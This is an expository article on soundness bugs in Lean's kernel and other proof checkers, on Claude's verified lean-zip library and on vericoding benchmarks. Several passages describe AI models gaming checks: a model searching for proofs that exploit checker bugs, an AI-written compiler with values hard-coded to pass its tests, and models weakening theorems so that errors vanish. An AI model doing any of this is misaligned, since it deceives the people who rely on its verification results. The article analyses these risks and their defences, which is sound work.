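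An error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement is a *soundness bug*. A single one is usually enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction:

```lean
def step (n : Nat) : Nat := if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1
def Collatz : Prop := ∀ n, 0 < n → ∃ k, step^[k] n = 1

example (h : False) : Collatz := h.elim
example (h : False) : ¬ Collatz := h.elim
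```

With the same bug, Kumar could equally have "proved" the conjecture.

### Two bugs in one proof

The Lean bug concerned inductive types that contain themselves inside another type. For example, a tree can consist of a list of smaller trees:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

This is a *nested* inductive type, which the kernel processes by generating a helper type to stand for `List Tree`. Problems arose when the outer type (`List` in this example) had a *phantom parameter*, meaning one that none of its constructors uses. The kernel dropped that parameter from the helper type and never checked the argument supplied for it, so it could accept an expression of the wrong type.

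Leonardo de Moura calls this an error in Lean's implementation, not its logic, in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the error because the elaborator checks those arguments, so an author had to write a program that passed the declaration directly to the kernel. The kernel normally catches the elaborator's mistakes, but here only the elaborator had the necessary check.

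Nanoda did check the parameter, but its older version failed to verify a type name in *projections*, the expressions that pick one component out of a structure. The false proof used the spot that Lean's kernel did not check to hold an expression that old nanoda would accept.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it had already been fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar published his repository on 25 July. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` and reported the Lean bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) records that a corrected release came out the same day and advises anyone who checks untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well.

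Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the two bugs came to light so close together, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find the Lean bug. If the model did use the report, it needed to find only one new bug to get past both checkers, as long as the user had not updated nanoda.

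### Other routes to a false theorem

Six days before that release, Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways.

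Other proof checkers have such bugs too. People working with Claude found seven in Rocq's kernel in early 2026. *Correct and Complete Type Checking and Certified Erasure for Coq, in Coq* puts the kernel's historical average at about one critical bug a year.

The security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without any bug in Lean's kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the company's staff were testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer when they found a mismatch in a function that extracts part of a string. For a very large starting position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean's tactic `native_decide` runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proof. Trail of Bits evaluated the same expression both ways, got two contradictory theorems, and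 derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

The failure was in the compiled code, which belongs to the trusted base only if a proof uses `native_decide`. Its use is visible in the proof's list of axioms, because the tactic adds an axiom to the standard three. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days after it.

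In September the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) described three more routes to `False`, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported after using the company's internal models:

- The kernel stored the equalities it had already confirmed and combined them, so that a = b and b = c gave a = c. Its equality test can miss true equalities, so this made some answers depend on the order of earlier tests. A specially built file could exploit the difference.
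- When the kernel could not tell whether an expression was a proof or ordinary data, it treated the expression as data instead of rejecting it. Nanoda accepted the resulting false proof too.
- Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for Lean programs, counts the references to each object. An attacker could overflow a counter and corrupt the kernel's memory, given a machine with at least 18 gigabytes free.

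All three need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. The flaws found in Lean compare as follows:

| Found by | What failed | What still catches the false proof |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar, with AI assistance | Lean's kernel and an old nanoda | Current nanoda |
| Hulin | Lean's kernel, with hostile code in the same process | Exporting the proof and checking it separately |
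| Trail of Bits | Compiled string function | Listing the axioms |
| Selsam (stored equalities) | Lean's kernel | Nanoda |
| Selsam (proof or data) | Lean's kernel and nanoda | Probably lean4lean |
| Selsam (reference counts) | Lean's runtime | Checkers that don't use the runtime |

### Exporting the proof and comparing the theorem

An exported proof contains only declarations and proof terms, so hostile code in the original project cannot run beside the kernel. This stops Hulin's bug but not Kumar's, which relies on a faulty declaration that is part of the exported data.

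The standard tool for checking untrusted proofs is *comparator*. The person who wants a theorem proved writes a challenge file that states it, with `sorry` in place of a proof. Whoever proves the theorem submits a solution file with the same statement and a proof. A configuration file names the theorem and lists the axioms that the proof may use. The sample configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, allows only the three standard axioms.

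Comparing the two files shows when an author has redefined a well-known name. The list of axioms excludes both `sorry` and compiled code, so comparator would have rejected the Trail of Bits proof. Rute (2025) had proposed checks of this kind for AI-generated proofs and prize contests, and argued that developers should treat any way around them as seriously as a kernel bug.

Comparator can also run nanoda, but the sample configuration turns this off. A user who copies it relies on Lean's kernel alone, which would not have been enough in July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, of which five fix soundness bugs and a sixth fixes a possible one. Exporting and comparing are enough to stop four of these six bugs, but stopping the other two, including the Collatz bug, depends on an external checker. Comparator may also have bugs. An older description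 on Ecosyste.ms' *Comparator* warned that nobody had independently tested its resistance to malicious files.

### How independent the checkers are

The term "small kernel" can understate how much a checker does. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the kernel's tasks, which include inferring types, reducing expressions, deciding whether two expressions are definitionally equal, validating inductive types and generating their recursors. A kernel may also have fast routines for numbers and strings. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for large-number arithmetic, because bugs in older versions could lead to unsound results in rare cases.

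The Lean Kernel Arena tests checkers on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, including programs written in COBOL and TeX. A checker may decline a test if it doesn't support some feature, and the arena also counts crashes and timeouts as declined.

| Checker | Language | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
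| Official kernel | C++ | 97 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 | 148 (2 declined) | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | Lean | 97 | 143 (7 wrongly rejected) | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | Lean | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | Rust | 94 (3 declined) | 144 (6 declined) | 9.6 min |

None of these five accepted an invalid proof. That is reassuring about errors the tests cover, but developers can fix their programs until they pass a public test, so the scores don't measure how many unknown bugs remain.

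Writing checkers in different programming languages doesn't guarantee that they are independent either. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types was a port of the official kernel's. The experimental checker in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* started as a copy of nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written entirely by Claude Code agents as sound by construction on whatever it accepts. That kernel accepted two invalid proofs. If the same model writes a proof and one of the programs that check it, the same misunderstanding of Lean's rules may also affect both.

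The arena's results contain some direct evidence of shared mistakes. Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, for a total of 29 errors. Six of these errors were on a single test about nested inductive types, which belong to the part of the theory where Kumar's bug was. Two pairs among those six checkers have related names and probably share code, but counting each pair as one project still leaves four projects with the same error.

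### What a proof about a checker can establish

A checker is a program, so its developers can try to prove it correct. Lean4lean was built partly for this purpose. Carneiro has proved parts of it correct and found a soundness bug in the process. The proved parts evidently did not include the code with the Collatz bug.

Mint, which reported the formal proofs about con-leche and con-ron, did not give their assumptions, and these make a large difference to what such a theorem means. Write Accepts(p, A) if a checker accepts p as a proof of A. The strongest guarantee against contradictions would be

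for every p, not Accepts(p, False).

If the checker can handle every valid Lean proof, this guarantee implies that Lean's logic is consistent, meaning it cannot prove a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent system with clearly specified axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So Lean cannot prove the guarantee for such a checker without extra assumptions, unless Lean is inconsistent, in which case the proof would be worthless.

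There are still useful theorems that Gödel's result allows:

- **Agreement with the rules.** If Accepts(p, A), then Lean's rules, written out as a formal definition, really do give p the type A. This would exclude programming errors like the Collatz bug. It doesn't establish that the rules are consistent.
- **Consistency from a stronger assumption.** If one assumes an axiom beyond those of Lean, or simply assumes that Lean is consistent, then the checker never accepts a proof of `False`.
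- **Consistency for part of Lean.** A checker might refuse proofs that go above a fixed level in the hierarchy `Type`, `Type 1`, `Type 2` and so on. Lean can use higher levels to prove that the permitted part is consistent.

Con-leche and con-ron need a theorem of one of these kinds, or a combination. Even a proof that they agree with the rules would be valuable, since every kernel failure described above broke those rules. Both programs decline some valid proofs. This may indicate that they cover only part of Lean, but the evidence is inconclusive because at least two of those tests concern only how the exported file numbers its entries.

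*Correct and Complete Type Checking* already provides a checker for most of Rocq's kernel and proves in Rocq that the checker follows the formal rules. The proof assumes that evaluation in the core language always terminates. Rocq can't prove this about its own logic, because such a proof would also show that the logic is consistent.

If Lean's logic were inconsistent, even a bug-free checker could accept a proof of `False`, but it is fairly safe to assume that Lean is consistent. Lean is *equiconsistent* with ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, plus the assumption for each number n that at least n *inaccessible cardinals* exist. This means that if either system contains a contradiction, so does the other. Inaccessible cardinals are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Many mathematicians already accept them, and few expect them to cause a contradiction. Because Lean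 is stronger than ZFC, it can prove that ZFC is consistent without violating Gödel's theorem, and SnO2WMaN (2025) announced a formal proof of this in *FFL Monthly Report 2025/10*. The matching argument for Lean exists on paper, but nobody had formalized it as of January 2026, according to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026).

A theorem about a checker also doesn't cover the programs the checker runs on. Con-leche is written in Lean, so it runs on Lean's runtime, which had the reference-counting bug and another flaw that the lean-zip developers encountered. Con-ron is written in Rust and avoids that runtime, but a proof about it needs an accurate formal account of what Rust code does.

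### When a model searches for a proof that passes

Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for using several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This works very well for honest mistakes. Suppose three checkers each accept one faulty proof in a million. If their errors are independent, only one faulty proof in 10¹⁸ gets past all three.

That calculation assumes that faulty proofs arise without regard to the checkers. If a model keeps trying proofs until all three checkers accept one, its chance of getting a false proof accepted depends on whether each checker has a bug it can exploit, not on how rarely an ordinary mistake would trigger that bug. Suppose each checker independently has a 30 per cent chance of containing such a bug. The chance that all three do is then 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but 2.7 per cent is so much larger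 than one in 10¹⁸ that the usual argument can't simply carry over.

A false proof can pass several checkers even if they don't share a bug. Kumar's proof combined two unrelated bugs, and reinforcement learning against three checkers would reward any combination of bugs that gets a proof past all three.

One reply is that every additional checker still makes the search harder. The 2.7 per cent is close to an upper limit because the bugs must also work together in a single file, and two bugs that need different kinds of declaration may be impossible to combine. Six checkers with the same 30 per cent chance would lower the figure to below 0.1 per cent, provided the bugs are independent. A checker proved to follow Lean's rules could give more protection than several ordinary ones, since the model would have to find an error in the formal rules or in the software the checker depends on.

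A better reply is that the author has to publish a fixed file, while other people can go on improving the checkers and writing new ones. A model can search only against the programs it has access to. Kumar's file passed a week-old version of nanoda but not the current one, and anyone can rerun an old proof when a new checker appears. Developers who train a model against Lean can get some of the same benefit immediately by keeping one checker out of training and using it only on finished proofs. This works only if that checker is not a port of one the model trained against.

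The models that find these bugs also help to remove them. After Selsam's reports, Lean's developers fixed the three faults and made the kernel type-check the recursors it generates, which guards against undiscovered errors. It is too early to tell whether such bugs are becoming rarer. Three ways to prove `False` were found within weeks of the August fixes, and a model that finds the next one could use it in a proof before anyone reports it.

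## lean-zip: a compression library with a machine-checked proof

zlib is a C library that compresses data without losing any of it. It uses a method named DEFLATE, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. Web servers, PNG images and a great many other programs depend on it. In early 2026 Claude rewrote zlib's compressor and decompressor in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. The result is part of a package named lean-zip.

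### How Claude wrote it

Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), directed the experiment. According to de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude worked with little guidance, no special tools and no special training in theorem proving. There were four steps:

1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format, including DEFLATE.
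2. The new version passed zlib's existing test suite.
3. Claude proved its key properties as theorems.
4. Claude started on a faster version, with a proof that it is equivalent to the readable one. This step was unfinished when de Moura wrote.

De Moura doesn't give the hours, the computing cost or the number of lines. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) says ten agents worked on lean-zip, but this may be a mix-up with Radix, a small verified programming language. De Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, says ten agents built Radix in a weekend, with 52 theorems in about 7,400 lines.

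The software engineer Adam Langley, inspired by lean-zip, wrote a smaller Lean project, a decompressor for the newer Zstandard format. He had language models prove four properties of its decoding table. One is that, for every symbol in use and every possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states can lead to that next state. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the proofs took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the usage that a $20 monthly subscription allows. The models first had to change the code that builds the table, because Langley's imperative style made it hard to reason about.

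The theorem was not new in 2026, but this time a general-purpose model wrote the proof. In a doctoral thesis, Senjak (2018) had written a compressor in Coq and proved that Deflate decompression reverses it, which he believed was a first. Carlsson and Rönning (2022) attempted something similar in their master's thesis, *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL*, using the CakeML compiler to extend the guarantee to the executable program.

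### What the theorem states

With some names changed, the main theorem that de Moura published in February 2026 is:

```lean
theorem zlibRoundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (small : data.size < 2 ^ 30) :
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) = .ok data
```

Under propositions as types, this is a function with three arguments that returns a proof of the last line.

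The first argument, `data`, is any sequence of bytes. It could be a novel, a photograph or random noise, and it can be empty.

The second, `level`, sets how much computation the compressor spends on saving space. zlib's levels run from 0 to 9, but a `UInt8` can be any whole number from 0 to 255, so the theorem also covers levels above 9.

The third, `small`, is a proof that the data is smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes (1 GiB). This limit comes from the correctness proof, not from compression itself. A decompressor loops until it reaches an end marker, which a damaged file may not have, but Lean requires a guarantee that the loop stops. One solution is to give the loop a counter, called *fuel*, that goes down at every step. The correctness proof must then show that the fuel lasts long enough, and Claude picked a size limit for which it could show this. De Moura thinks a human engineer would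 probably have removed the limit.

The last line equates the result with `.ok data`. The decompressor returns either `.ok` with some bytes or an error, so this equation rules out both errors and any change to the data.

By June 2026 the Lean FRO was presenting a more general version:

```lean
theorem zlibRoundTrip' (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (limit : Nat) (fits : data.size ≤ limit) :
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (ZlibEncode.compress data level) limit
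      = .ok data
```

Here the caller chooses the maximum output size, `limit`, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it. Setting `limit` to 1 GiB gives the old guarantee.

### What the theorem leaves out

A program can satisfy this kind of theorem without compressing anything:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (_level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompress (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data

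theorem roundTrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data := rfl
```

Both functions return their input unchanged, and the proof is one word. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that lean-zip makes files smaller. It also doesn't guarantee that lean-zip can read files from other programs, since a compressor and decompressor that both implemented the zlib standard with the same mistake would still recover the original data. The evidence for compatibility comes mainly from the test suite.

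The theorem also doesn't cover malformed input, because it applies only to decompressor input produced by `ZlibEncode.compress`. The zlib format ends with a checksum so that a decompressor can detect damage, but a decompressor that ignored the checksum and returned corrupted data would still satisfy the theorem. The Lean language, rather than this theorem, rules out some failures on malformed files, such as reading past the end of an array.

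Memory use is a practical danger because DEFLATE can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a hostile 10-megabyte file can expand to 10 gigabytes. In the *lean-zip* documentation, Morrison (kim-em) warns that the functions that process data in pieces have no built-in limit on output, so callers have to track its size themselves. The documentation also describes an attack on file extraction, in which another program on the same machine replaces a directory with a link to somewhere else after lean-zip creates it but before lean-zip writes a file there. Theorems about functions from bytes to bytes cannot rule out this attack.

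The proof leaves out speed for a similar reason. Two functions that return the same result for every input are equal in Lean, even if one takes a thousand times as long. Langley's Zstandard decoder is ten times slower than the standard program. He points out that Lean updates an array in place only if nothing else in the program refers to it. Otherwise it makes a copy, so one stray reference can slow a program drastically without affecting any theorem about its output.

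The fourth step of the lean-zip project addresses speed. If `fast x = slow x` for every x, everything proved about the results of `slow` also holds for `fast`, so a programmer can optimize freely as long as they prove that equation. Langley also tried to prove that optimized machine code matched its Lean counterpart, but this worked only for tiny functions.

A programmer who copies the examples in lean-zip's documentation appears to get C code that the proof doesn't cover. The package includes bindings to the original C library alongside the Lean version, and the documentation introduces the package as "Lean 4 bindings for zlib and Zstandard compression". The examples call `Zlib.compress`, while the theorem is about `ZlibEncode.compress`.

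### Searching for bugs

In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan set a Claude agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, mainly by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the C library, because they showed that the code was verified, which might have led the agent to stop early.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours, alongside other tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 files by hand based on past attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code, but it found two bugs elsewhere, according to kirancodes.me.

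The first bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Each entry in a ZIP file begins with a header that includes the entry's compressed size. The function `readExact` requested that many bytes without checking the number against the file's size. A 156-byte file whose header listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. An attacker could use such a file for *denial of service*, making a program unavailable to its users. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

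The second was a *heap buffer overflow* in Lean's runtime, which is written in C++. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Whole numbers in C++ have a fixed size, and on a 64-bit machine this sum starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. For n = 2⁶⁴ − 1 the runtime therefore reserved

(24 + 2⁶⁴ − 1) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23 bytes,

and then read as much of the file as there was into that space. Data that spills past the end of a buffer can overwrite other parts of memory, and attackers often use such errors to take control of a program. Every version of Lean 4 had the bug. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026), released on 14 April, fixed it by checking the arithmetic. An impossible request now causes an out-of-memory error, so a crafted file could still stop a program that doesn't check sizes itself, although it could no longer corrupt memory this way.

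### What the bugs mean for the proof

The archive reader had no theorems, so the denial of service is a case of missing specification. A suitable specification would require n to be at most the number of bytes in the file. `readExact` could take a proof of this as an argument, as `lookup` took a proof that its index was in range. The reader would then have to check the header before calling `readExact`.

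A more precise result type would not have been enough. Langley's decoder also has a function, `readExact`, whose type guarantees that the returned array has exactly n bytes. But the guarantee applies only if the function returns, so it does not protect against a request for several exabytes.

The overflow is harder to deal with because no additional theorem about lean-zip would have prevented it. In Lean's logic, an array of bytes can have any length, and 24 + n is always larger than n. The theorem describes the running program only if the compiler and runtime implement Lean's definitions faithfully, and here the runtime did not. However, the overflow happens only when the requested size is within 24 bytes of 2⁶⁴, and the theorem's first version covers only data below 2³⁰ bytes.

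Many readers on Hacker News objected to the title of Gopinathan's post, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, because neither bug was in the proved code. One commenter noted that fixing the runtime and adding proofs for the archive reader would not change the existing proof. Gopinathan answered that the whole executable is a fair target, because someone who loses money to a buffer overflow will find little comfort in learning that the faulty line was in the runtime, especially if the software was advertised as formally verified.

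Both bugs left the theorem intact, as the commenters say, but Gopinathan is right about the product, which is what people install. The announcement contributed to the confusion, because de Moura's slides say that Claude "proved the code correct", whereas the theorem establishes one property of two functions. Some commenters were also reassured that the bug was in the runtime and not in the kernel, but that distinction was weaker than they thought. By September, Trail of Bits had used a memory bug in compiled code to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

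The clean result for the Lean code is good evidence that writing a library in Lean prevents memory errors, but weaker evidence for the value of the main theorem. The reported results concern crashes and memory errors, not files altered by compression and decompression. Lean's checks on array indices would have prevented most such errors even without the theorem. The C original, zlib, has a worse record. According to zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, one function could write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer in versions 1.2.8 to 1.3.2. Claude Opus 5.5 found another bug that could write uninitialized memory into a compressed file.

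Gopinathan compares the outcome with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq. Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other C compilers on randomly generated programs. They found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but found some in its unverified front end.

### The cost of verification before AI

CompCert and seL4, an operating system kernel verified in Isabelle, are the usual examples of how much work verification takes without AI. ImperialViolet reports that the seL4 engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. Kleppmann puts the 2009 version of seL4 at 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years, or about 23 lines of proof and half a working day per line of C. Xavier Leroy, who led CompCert, reported in 2009 that the project had taken about 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years.

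Unverified code from AI is now far cheaper. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a 100,000-line C compiler for about $20,000, or 20 cents a line. It can compile the Linux kernel, but de Moura says it contains values hard-coded to pass the test suite. CompCert's proof rules out such tricks because it must hold for every program the compiler accepts.

The 2026 verification project with the best figures concerns Move, a language for programs that run on the Sui and Aptos blockchains. Move's *borrow checker* rejects programs that use references to data in ways that could go wrong, such as changing a value while another part of the program still relies on it. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore formalized the checker in Lean with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He proved that a function the checker accepts never reaches any of the errors the checker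 is meant to prevent.

The proof has two parts. *Progress* means that a program in a valid state can always take its next step, and *preservation* means that every step leads to another valid state. Preservation needs an argument for each of Move's 23 kinds of statement, and Sergey's proof uses 153 lemmas to cover them. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs that broke. Sergey had to supply the new ideas, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

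The whole formalization has 39,000 lines and took 27 working days. It is nearly as long as the early CompCert development and took about a twenty-fifth of the time, but this comparison overstates the AI's speedup because Leroy was also designing a compiler and models tend to write long proofs. De Moura estimates that the same work would have taken five to six months without AI, which would mean Claude made it four or five times faster. This estimate is a judgement, since nobody has done the same work without AI.

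Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, is the closest of these projects to ordinary software development. Microsoft is rewriting the library in Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean functions, and the team proves theorems about those functions. The engineers write Rust as they normally would and ship that code, whereas in the lean-zip project Claude rewrote the program in Lean. Microsoft Research's report on the verified algorithms dates from July 2026, according to Lean FRO's *About*. Son Ho, who works on the project, says the team verifies code faster than it can write it.

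| Project | What the proof establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 version | The kernel's C code behaves as its specification describes | The C compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware |
| CompCert | The compiled program behaves as the C source allows | The formal definitions of C and assembly language, and the tools that turn the Coq code into an executable |
| lean-zip | Decompression reverses compression | Lean's compiler and runtime |
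| Move borrow checker | Accepted functions never reach the errors the checker should prevent | The Lean model matches the Move software that the blockchains run |
| SymCrypt | Cryptographic code in Rust meets its specification | Charon, Aeneas and the Rust compiler |

All five also rely on the kernel of a proof assistant and on a specification that expresses what people want.

Developers can sometimes remove an assumption with more work. Later research on seL4 extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the C compiler. SampCert, a Lean library that adds calibrated random noise to protect private data, uses its own translator in place of Lean's compiler, so users have to trust the translator instead. Amazon uses the translated code in a commercial service.

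The gap between a program and its translation creates a particular problem for cryptography. An attacker can sometimes work out a secret key by measuring how long a calculation takes, so good cryptographic code takes the same time whatever the key is. A proof that a Lean function returns the right answer doesn't cover timing, because timing is not part of the function. De Moura acknowledges that proofs about timing need a more detailed model of the machine.

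### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. When a programmer changes the code, the proof may fail and need repair, even if the new code is correct. The seL4 team used the term *proof engineering* for structuring proofs so that these repairs stay manageable.

Automatic solvers reduce the initial work but can make upkeep harder. De Moura also created Z3, a widely used solver that found thousands of defects at Microsoft. But its proofs were too fragile for whole programs, because a minor edit could break a working proof. Rewording a specification without changing its meaning, or updating the solver, can also break a proof. Lean stores an explicit proof term, which remains valid as long as the definitions and the kernel's rules stay the same. But the tactic script that generates the term may need repairs after a new release, as Anthropic's Fermat proof did.

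Some projects can't avoid constant change. Amazon is building a verified compiler for its Trainium chips, whose instruction set changes several times a week. The project has about 200,000 lines of Lean so far. SymCrypt's developers keep adding versions of their algorithms for specific processors. De Moura calls the burden on SymCrypt real and unavoidable but says it has stayed manageable.

Amazon took a different approach for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove theorems about a Lean model that is about a tenth the size of the Rust program customers use. Every night they run about 100 million random tests to compare the two. They don't release a version unless the model, the proofs and the tests are all current. The tests can miss a difference between the model and the program, a gap that SymCrypt's method closes. But engineers can optimize the Rust code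 without breaking any proofs, as long as its behaviour stays the same.

Langley argues that AI could make most proof engineering unnecessary. Once a theorem's statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, so a model can discard a broken proof and write a new one. He sees two difficulties. A small change to a detailed type can spread to every type that depends on it, and the effort of finding proofs may grow too fast in large systems for models to keep up.

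Checking time is another limit, since Lean has to recheck the affected proofs after every change. In one test, the time taken by Lean's ordinary tactic framework grew faster than the length of the program being verified. The Lean FRO has built a new framework, SymM, whose time grew in proportion to length on the same test. In preliminary results, Velvet, a verifier in Lean that used to run about three times slower than Dafny, ran faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks after moving to SymM.

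AI can also help move proofs from one proof assistant to another. *lf-lean* describes how Theorem Labs translated all 1,276 statements in a Rocq textbook into Lean with about two days of human work. The company estimates that people would have needed 2.75 years. Textbook exercises are short and well organized, so this comparison probably overstates the time AI would save on a project like CompCert.

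When an edit to the code breaks a proof, the proof may need updating, or the edit may have introduced a bug. A model that is allowed to change the code, the proof and the theorem can make the error disappear by weakening the theorem. Langley's models changed the code they were verifying, which did no harm because the four properties stayed the same. A team that lets AI repair its proofs therefore needs to keep the theorem statements under human review.

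## Benchmarks for verified code and the problem of wrong specifications

lean-zip shows that a model can produce one verified library, but not how often models succeed at this kind of work. To measure that, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 formal specifications of programs. They coined the word *vericoding* for writing a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. In *vibe coding*, by contrast, a model writes code from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything about it. The nine models they tested together solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust and 27 per cent in Lean.

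Scores in Lean have risen steeply since then. But a solved task shows only that the program meets the written specification, and a 2026 audit found that half the specifications in one of the test sets were wrong.

### Tasks and scoring

One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers. In slightly simplified form, the Lean version is:

```lean
def Bits (v : List Nat) : Prop := ∀ b ∈ v, b = 0 ∨ b = 1

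def value : List Nat → Nat
  | []     => 0
  | b :: v => b + 2 * value v

def add (v w : List Nat) : List Nat := sorry

theorem add_correct (v w : List Nat) (hv : Bits v) (hw : Bits w) :
    Bits (add v w) ∧ value (add v w) = value v + value w := sorry
```

`value` converts a list of binary digits, lowest digit first, into a number, so `[0, 1, 1]` gives 6. The model has to replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second with a proof. It can add helper functions and lemmas, or rewrite the program if another method is easier to prove correct. The model gets no description in ordinary language. When Bursuc and colleagues added descriptions to one set of tasks, the models did no better.

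The specifications come from earlier verification benchmarks, collections of programming problems, and the documentation of mathematical software such as NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Where a source had no formal specification, the researchers had a language model write one. They also used models to translate specifications between Dafny, Lean and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. After they removed specifications that failed to compile or pass other quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained.

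A model had five attempts at each task, or ten for arithmetic on very large numbers, and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. It could not edit the specification. A separate program rejected answers that bypassed the checker, for example by using `sorry` in Lean or `assume(false)` in Verus, which makes the verifier assume a contradiction.

### Why Dafny came out ahead

The table gives the percentage of tasks that at least one of the nine models solved:

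| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Rust (Verus) | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, programming problems | 83.0 | 38.8 | 38.5 |
| DafnyBench | 71.9 | 34.8 | 34.1 |
| VerifiedCogen | 95.9 | 77.9 | 44.2 |
| VERINA, introductory exercises | 87.3 | 46.8 | 25.4 |
| HumanEval, short functions | 93.2 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
| BigNum, very large numbers | 48.4 | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| NumPy, simple specifications | 75.9 | 37.9 | 52.5 |
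| NumPy, Hoare triples | 77.9 | 55.8 | 7.6 |
| All | 82.2 | 44.3 | 26.8 |

The best single model solved 67.5 per cent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 per cent in Verus and 17.9 per cent in Lean. The Lean figure excludes 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS because their weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions.

Dafny's automatic solver doesn't seem to fully explain its lead over Lean, where the model has to write the whole proof. Verus also uses an automatic solver, but it trails Dafny by 38 points and leads Lean by only about half that. On the tasks from APPS and DafnyBench, which make up nearly half of the total, Verus and Lean are less than a point apart.

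The solver may still help Verus more than these numbers suggest, because the Verus tasks are harder. Rust's integers have a fixed size, unlike Dafny's unbounded ones, so a Verus proof also has to show that no calculation overflows. Bursuc and colleagues add that some specifications got worse when translated to Verus, and that models have seen less Verus code because the language is newer.

Much of Lean's shortfall against Verus comes from one source, a set of NumPy tasks written as Hoare triples. A *Hoare triple* consists of a *precondition* that the input must satisfy, a program, and a *postcondition* that the output must satisfy. These tasks rely on a Lean feature that was new in 2025, and the models solved only 7.6 per cent of them. Without this source, Lean's overall success rate would be about 33 per cent and Verus's about 40, while Dafny's would still be above 80. Bursuc and colleagues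 attribute Lean's low scores mostly to the models being trained on mathematics instead of program proofs. They also point out that people writing Lean see the current goal at all times, whereas the models got feedback only five times per task.

Later results support both explanations. The HumanEval tasks in Lean come from a benchmark called CLEVER, and in 2025 the nine models together solved 8.1 per cent of them. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 alone wrote and proved programs for 65 per cent. The model had up to an hour per step and could use Lean throughout, so better models and more feedback both contributed. Lean's low score in 2025 was therefore due more to the models and their tools than to any lasting disadvantage of writing proofs without a solver. Nobody has given one model the same tasks and the same amount of feedback in all three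 languages, so each factor's share of the gap is not known precisely.

### Splitting a proof into simpler lemmas

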